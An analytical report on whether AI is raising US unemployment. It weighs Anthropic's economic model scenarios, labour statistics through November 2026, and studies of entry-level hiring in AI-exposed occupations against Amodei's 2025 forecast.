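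The typical respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. That respondent also expected about half of this use to be automation, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job. When the economists ran each person's answers through the model, the median unemployment rate was 4.6%, which the web page rounds to about 5%. The middle half of the results fell between roughly 4% and 6%. According to Anthropic, about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

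The model calculated the 4.6% unemployment rate from survey respondents' answers to other questions; none of them forecast a rate. The figure covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions (the survey had asked many of the others about 2027 instead of 2030). For everything the survey did not ask about, including new tasks and the speed of pay cuts, Korinek and colleagues used the values from the substantial scenario, which helps explain why the typical result was so close to that scenario's.

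The capability estimates may also be too high. Judging by the list of tasks, knowledge workers thought AI would be able to do 71% of knowledge work, but they thought it would be able to cover only 27% of their own working hours. Either they know their own jobs better than other people's, or they underestimate how replaceable they are.

### Doubts about the extreme scenario

Anthropic published its reviewers' unresolved criticisms along with the model. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. A bigger effect would raise growth, and also unemployment if the new ideas made AI better at replacing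 people.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) used a different model, from the research group Epoch AI, and found that growth takes off more easily than they had expected. The economist Ben Moll, one of Anthropic's reviewers, is much more sceptical. According to Nolan, Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade, and Moll suspects that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own part of the economy to the rest.

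Moll has bet $40,000 that US GDP per person won't grow by 15% or more within a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). His side staked $240,000 in total against $60,000, so the bet makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of such growth below 20%, and for his opponents only if they put it above 20%. Growth in the last year of the extreme scenario would be just about enough for his opponents to win. But unemployment could pass 10% without growth that fast, as in the version of the model with slower investment.

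Some reviewers questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink. Korinek and colleagues assume that when a task becomes 10% cheaper, people want only about 5% more of it, so even AI that merely assists workers reduces the number needed. Published estimates of this increase in demand vary, and some are high enough for those occupations to grow, as in the Jevons paradox Amodei cited in May. Stronger demand would lower unemployment in the modest scenario but make little difference in the extreme one, where AI does 90% of its work without people.

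The two groups of workers are also very broad. Anthropic's web page suggests that coders may have to become electricians or nurses, yet the paper's classification includes registered nurses, and even shop cashiers, among knowledge workers. If employers keep hiring nurses, some displaced workers could find jobs without leaving the group, and unemployment would be lower. But anyone who switches groups in the model immediately earns the going wage in the new one. A 45-year-old manager who would have to start as an apprentice electrician might hold out longer for another office job, which would keep unemployment higher.

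### What the model leaves out

Nolan and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* both point out the model's most serious omission, the effect of job losses on consumer spending. Including it would raise the model's unemployment figure, possibly by a lot, because the jobs that are supposed to absorb displaced office workers depend on customers. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would lower the figure during construction.

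The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises. A collapse in AI investment would raise unemployment at first, though it might also slow automation.

The model also leaves out robots. In the extreme scenario, builders, drivers and cleaners are safe from AI and their wages rise by a third. If robots took over some of that work, those occupations would lay people off just as millions of office workers needed them to hire, and unemployment would rise above 11.9%. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

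Government incentives for employers to keep staff, of the kind Anthropic proposed in June, would lower the unemployment rate for a time, while generous long-term benefits might raise it by letting people search longer for work. The paper estimates that, in the extreme scenario, keeping knowledge workers' total income where it would have been without AI would cost about 9% of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy could cover this because as a whole it would gain almost three times what knowledge workers lose.

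Finally, nobody in the model gives up looking for work. If unemployed people making up 2% of the labour force stopped looking, the official rate would fall from 11.9% to 10.1%.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the unemployment rate could look normal that year even in the extreme scenario, much as Amodei's doubling argument of July 2025 implied. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains were growing. Those figures would give an earlier warning than the unemployment rate.

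## What US employment data have shown since May 2025

US unemployment is slightly lower than it was when Amodei gave his first warning. It was 4.2% in May 2025, reached 4.5% that November, and was down to 4.0% in November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 4 December. Over the same period, employers have hired fewer young people into the office jobs that AI can do best, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

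### The overall rate

| Month | All workers | Recent graduates, in the quarter that includes that month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| February 2026 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| June 2026 | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| September 2026 | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | Not yet published |

The unemployment rate has fallen since November 2025 because the labour force shrank by about a million, not because more people were in work. Over those twelve months, the number of people in work fell from 163.8 to 163.6 million and the number of unemployed fell from 7.8 to 6.9 million. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, calls the smaller labour force the wrong reason for a lower rate. If the same share of the population had been in the labour force as a year earlier, and none of the extra people had found work, the rate would have been 5.0%.

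That is an upper limit, because many of the missing people have presumably retired. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell from 5.8 million in January to 5.5 million in November, when it should have risen if AI had driven large numbers to give up looking. The economist Guy Berger doubts that the labour force is really shrinking yet. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026), he expects unemployment to keep falling into early 2027 even with few new jobs.

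Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, who hold most of the senior office jobs, unemployment fell from 2.6% in May 2025 to 2.4% in November 2026. But employment at banks, insurers and related firms has fallen by 129,000 since it peaked in May 2025, the month of Amodei's warning. Finance was one of the industries Axios named at the time, but the Bureau's figures don't show why the jobs were lost.

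### Young graduates

According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.7% in the fourth. Quartz (2026) gives 5.7% for the first quarter of 2026, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on AI and careers, gives 5.6% for the second. By the third quarter the rate had fallen to 5.2%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report on the bank's latest update. The rate was 3.6% in March 2019, so these graduates are worse off than before the pandemic, but most of the increase came before Amodei's warning.

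In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of employed recent graduates worked in occupations that don't normally require a degree, the same share as at the end of 2025.

Unemployment is much higher among the youngest graduates. HR Dive reports that 9.7% of people aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree were unemployed in September 2025, up from 6.8% a year earlier. Many of them had left college only that summer, and the group is so small that one month's rate is a poor guide to the trend.

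Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at a similar group a year later. They reasoned that any effect of AI should be easiest to see in June, July and August, when new graduates look for their first jobs and unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers for people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had finished studying. Unemployment in this group did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

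Also counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching added nearly two points to the rate, which still did not rise significantly in 2026. The data come from a monthly government survey that includes few graduates of that age, so a modest rise could have gone undetected, but a sudden collapse in graduate employment would have shown up.

### Unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI

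Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked for the effect by occupation instead of by age. Their March 2026 study is based on the Anthropic Economic Index, whose fourth edition drew on 2 million anonymised Claude conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

Massenkoff and McCrory started from a government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. They kept the tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, then checked which of these people were actually using Claude for at work. A task counts in full if Claude does it without a person and by half if Claude helps a person do it. Roughly,

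exposure = share of time on automated tasks + ½ × share of time on assisted tasks.

A paralegal who spends 30% of her time on tasks that firms now automate and 40% on tasks that Claude helps with would have an exposure of 50%. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Across computing and mathematical occupations, Claude covers 33% of tasks, although a language model could in theory speed up 94%.

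The measure covers only Claude, so it doesn't count an insurer that uses a rival's model to answer customers. Claude is also especially popular with programmers, which may raise their score relative to other occupations. But the measure is better than a list of what AI might do, because companies must use a technology before it can put anyone out of work.

The economists then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those whose exposure score was zero. The gap has hardly changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the small increase they measured is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2026 policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, used a different measure of exposure and similarly found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers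 and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. A quarter of the labour force is roughly 43 million people, so AI could have made about 430,000 of them unemployed without the study detecting it. That would add only 0.25 percentage points to the national rate. If AI raised national unemployment from 4.2% to 10% by displacing only people in this group, their unemployment rate would rise by about 23 points, and the method would detect the increase long before it got that large.

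Comparing unemployment between workers in occupations exposed to AI and other workers can understate AI's effect, though. If a laid-off analyst takes a bar job that a less qualified applicant would otherwise have got, unemployment rises among people who never worked in an exposed occupation, and the gap between the two groups narrows.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Hiring data show a different pattern. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They analysed records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and in August 2026 they extended the data to June of that year. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

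Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The headline result is the ratio of the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, or a shortfall of 19%.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages at these firms rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore see no sign of widespread job losses.

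The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, soon after Amodei's warning, and has grown by four points since. Comparisons with the study's earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% can make the growth look faster, but those figures came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm. The economists no longer emphasise that calculation because its results proved sensitive to how they set it up.

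The 19% shortfall compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second, the ratio becomes 90 ÷ 110, a shortfall of 18%, even though everyone still has a job. Such moves probably explain some of the real gap. They cannot explain all of it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms also fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

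Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the same pattern in the government's household survey. Each month about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that share has held steady. The share starting one in a highly exposed occupation has dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT appeared, that share was 14% lower than in 2022, a decline that is only just statistically significant. They found no such decline among workers over 25.

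Neither study can show that AI is the cause, because both compare occupations that differ in many other ways. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) comes closer. It covers 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of US programmers, and their use of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that went on sale to large companies in January 2023. Early buyers had already been hiring faster than other firms, so a simple comparison of buyers and non-buyers would mislead. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates when each firm was due to review its existing GitHub contract. Firms could buy Copilot more easily at a review, and they had set the dates before Copilot existed.

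A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still awaiting review. Firms that adopted because of the review cut their hiring of technical staff by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, but hiring of experienced ones did not fall. Adoption did not increase departures.

Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the design is the strongest of any study here. The same firms did not change their hiring of accountants after the reviews, as one would expect if Copilot rather than general cost-cutting explained the result. The data end in June 2025, before much more capable coding agents came out, so the study measures the effect of a fairly weak tool. Its result is also about programmers, the occupation where companies adopted AI first, and provides little evidence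 about trainee lawyers or consultants.

Other results conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites research that links AI to higher employment across whole sectors. It also cites a study of Census Bureau data in which hiring of young workers fell in AI-exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though part of that fall may have begun earlier. Job postings are consistent with the weaker hiring of young workers. *The Capability Transfer* reports that entry-level postings on the job site Indeed fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%.

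### Why the overall rate can stay steady

Young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force. If there would have been 5 million of them without AI, a 19% shortfall is 950,000 jobs, or about 0.6% of the labour force. Even if everyone affected were unemployed, AI would have added only about 0.6 percentage points to the national unemployment rate in three and a half years. If 19.3% were unemployed, the rate recently found among displaced workers, it would have added about 0.1 points, which is as much as the national rate typically moves from one month to the next.

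Massenkoff and McCrory note that some people who don't get a first office job may never be counted as unemployed. Those who do look for work often have no previous occupation to report, so they don't appear in statistics on unemployed programmers or analysts.

Existing staff keep their jobs. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study had 8,000 employees, so hiring 16 fewer technical staff in a quarter reduced its workforce by only 0.2% without anyone having to leave.

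Slower hiring can eliminate entry-level jobs quickly while barely affecting unemployment, so the entry-level half of Amodei's 2025 forecast could come true without the unemployment half. For example, a bank with 100 junior analysts, each promoted after two years, has to hire 50 a year to keep the number steady. If it hires only 25 a year, it will have 50 junior analysts after two years. Half of its entry-level jobs will be gone without any layoffs, and the 25 people a year it would otherwise have hired may all be working somewhere else.

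### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

When ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand, and technology firms were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring spree. Both would have reduced the hiring of young programmers even without AI, which makes AI's effect hard for economists to isolate.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested for the effects of over-hiring and interest rates. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their summary of the revised study, adds that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. These results suggest that over-hiring and interest rates don't explain everything, but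 they may still explain a lot. At firms that never bought Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon conclude that a wider contraction accounts for at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022.

Remote work is harder to rule out. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to it, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. The rate for graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 of those 0.6 points. One of the researchers, quoted by CBS News, argues that employers avoid putting new graduates on dispersed teams because they are harder to teach remotely. The Harvard economist David Deming also favours this explanation. He told NPR that junior hiring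 began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026).

The Stanford gap also remains after adjusting for remote work. But jobs that people can do from home and jobs that AI can do are both mostly done on a computer, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate with any statistical method. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that in some studies the apparent effect of AI is considerably weaker after accounting for remote work. Fairlie and Wu likewise found some link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and how easily an occupation can be done remotely.

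The Stanford gap shrinks when the economists adjust for the level of education an occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it is good at what colleges teach.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes recent graduates' high unemployment rate to a shortage of openings in all industries. Workers are staying in their jobs and employers are hiring less, which leaves few openings for people who need a first job. The institute's companion article adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This explanation is convincing for graduates' high unemployment rate, but less so for why, within the same age group, employment has fallen in exposed occupations and risen in others.

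Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* traces the shrinking job-market advantage of recent graduates back to the 2010s. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues accept that some of the divergence they measure began before ChatGPT. But they argue that by November 2022 young workers in AI-exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so the fading effects of the pandemic can't fully explain the later decline.

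AI has probably reduced junior hiring in programming and may have done so in other office work, but nobody has yet shown that it has raised unemployment.

### McCrory's forecast and Amodei's

In July 2026 McCrory brought together Anthropic's research on jobs in an essay on X. He found no significant effect so far and made his own forecast, which Lichtenberg quotes: "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now". McCrory added "at least not because of AI", so a rise in unemployment from an ordinary recession would not prove him wrong.

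He pointed out that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people and that employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades. Layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and workers were changing occupations no faster than before, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay. When he repeated his March study's comparison using newer data, unemployment had still not risen among exposed workers relative to others.

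He says this is because AI remains very uneven. There is no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handles every task, and people who know their field get better results from it and recover more often when it makes a mistake. He argues that the user's experience would matter less if the models were good enough to work alone.

McCrory and Amodei can both be right about timing. McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027, and the five-year period in Amodei's original warning ends in May 2030. If unemployment is still about 4% in July 2027, it could still reach 10% in the remaining 34 months. But McCrory's forecast rules out the faster versions of Amodei's warning, in which unemployment reaches 10% within two years.

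McCrory and Amodei disagree more about what AI does to work. McCrory describes a tool that makes skilled people more productive, while Amodei describes a general labour substitute. Lichtenberg considers McCrory's data hard to square with Amodei's description, because unemployment in exposed occupations should have begun to diverge if companies were already replacing junior consultants, lawyers and analysts on a large scale. That is a fair comment on the present, but Amodei himself argued that people stay employed while they still do the last 10% of a job. His argument therefore implies that in the years before the losses, no occupation is fully automated and exposed workers keep their jobs. McCrory's argument implies the same conditions, but permanently.

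McCrory acknowledges that this could change. He noted that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened, and that the effects could be far larger if AI speeds up its own development, though he doesn't expect that soon. He and Amodei therefore agree about which workers are most at risk and what might make things much worse.

### What eighteen months can show

By November 2026, 18 of the forecast's 60 months had passed. How much the calm should change anyone's mind depends on when they expected the damage. Take someone who in May 2025 gave a 50% chance that unemployment would reach 10% by May 2030, and thought it equally likely to happen in any month. Eighteen quiet months use up 30% of that chance, which leaves 35 points against the 50 for it never happening:

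35 ÷ (35 + 50) = 41%.

If the same person had expected nine-tenths of the risk to come after November 2026, the answer would be 45 ÷ 95, or 47%. The employment figures are therefore strong evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but only weak evidence against predictions of it for 2029.

The unemployment rate would have to rise from its current level by about 1.7 percentage points a year to reach 10% within the forecast period. That is possible, since the rate rose faster in the 2007–09 recession, but the economy was shrinking then.

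The data are more informative about junior jobs, although no series measures exactly what Amodei forecast. The Stanford shortfall is probably the closest. It grew from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% in May 2030. It would have to grow nearly twice as fast to reach 50% by then. Even a 50% shortfall would not mean that half of all entry-level office jobs had disappeared, because some of the young people counted as missing have taken other jobs.
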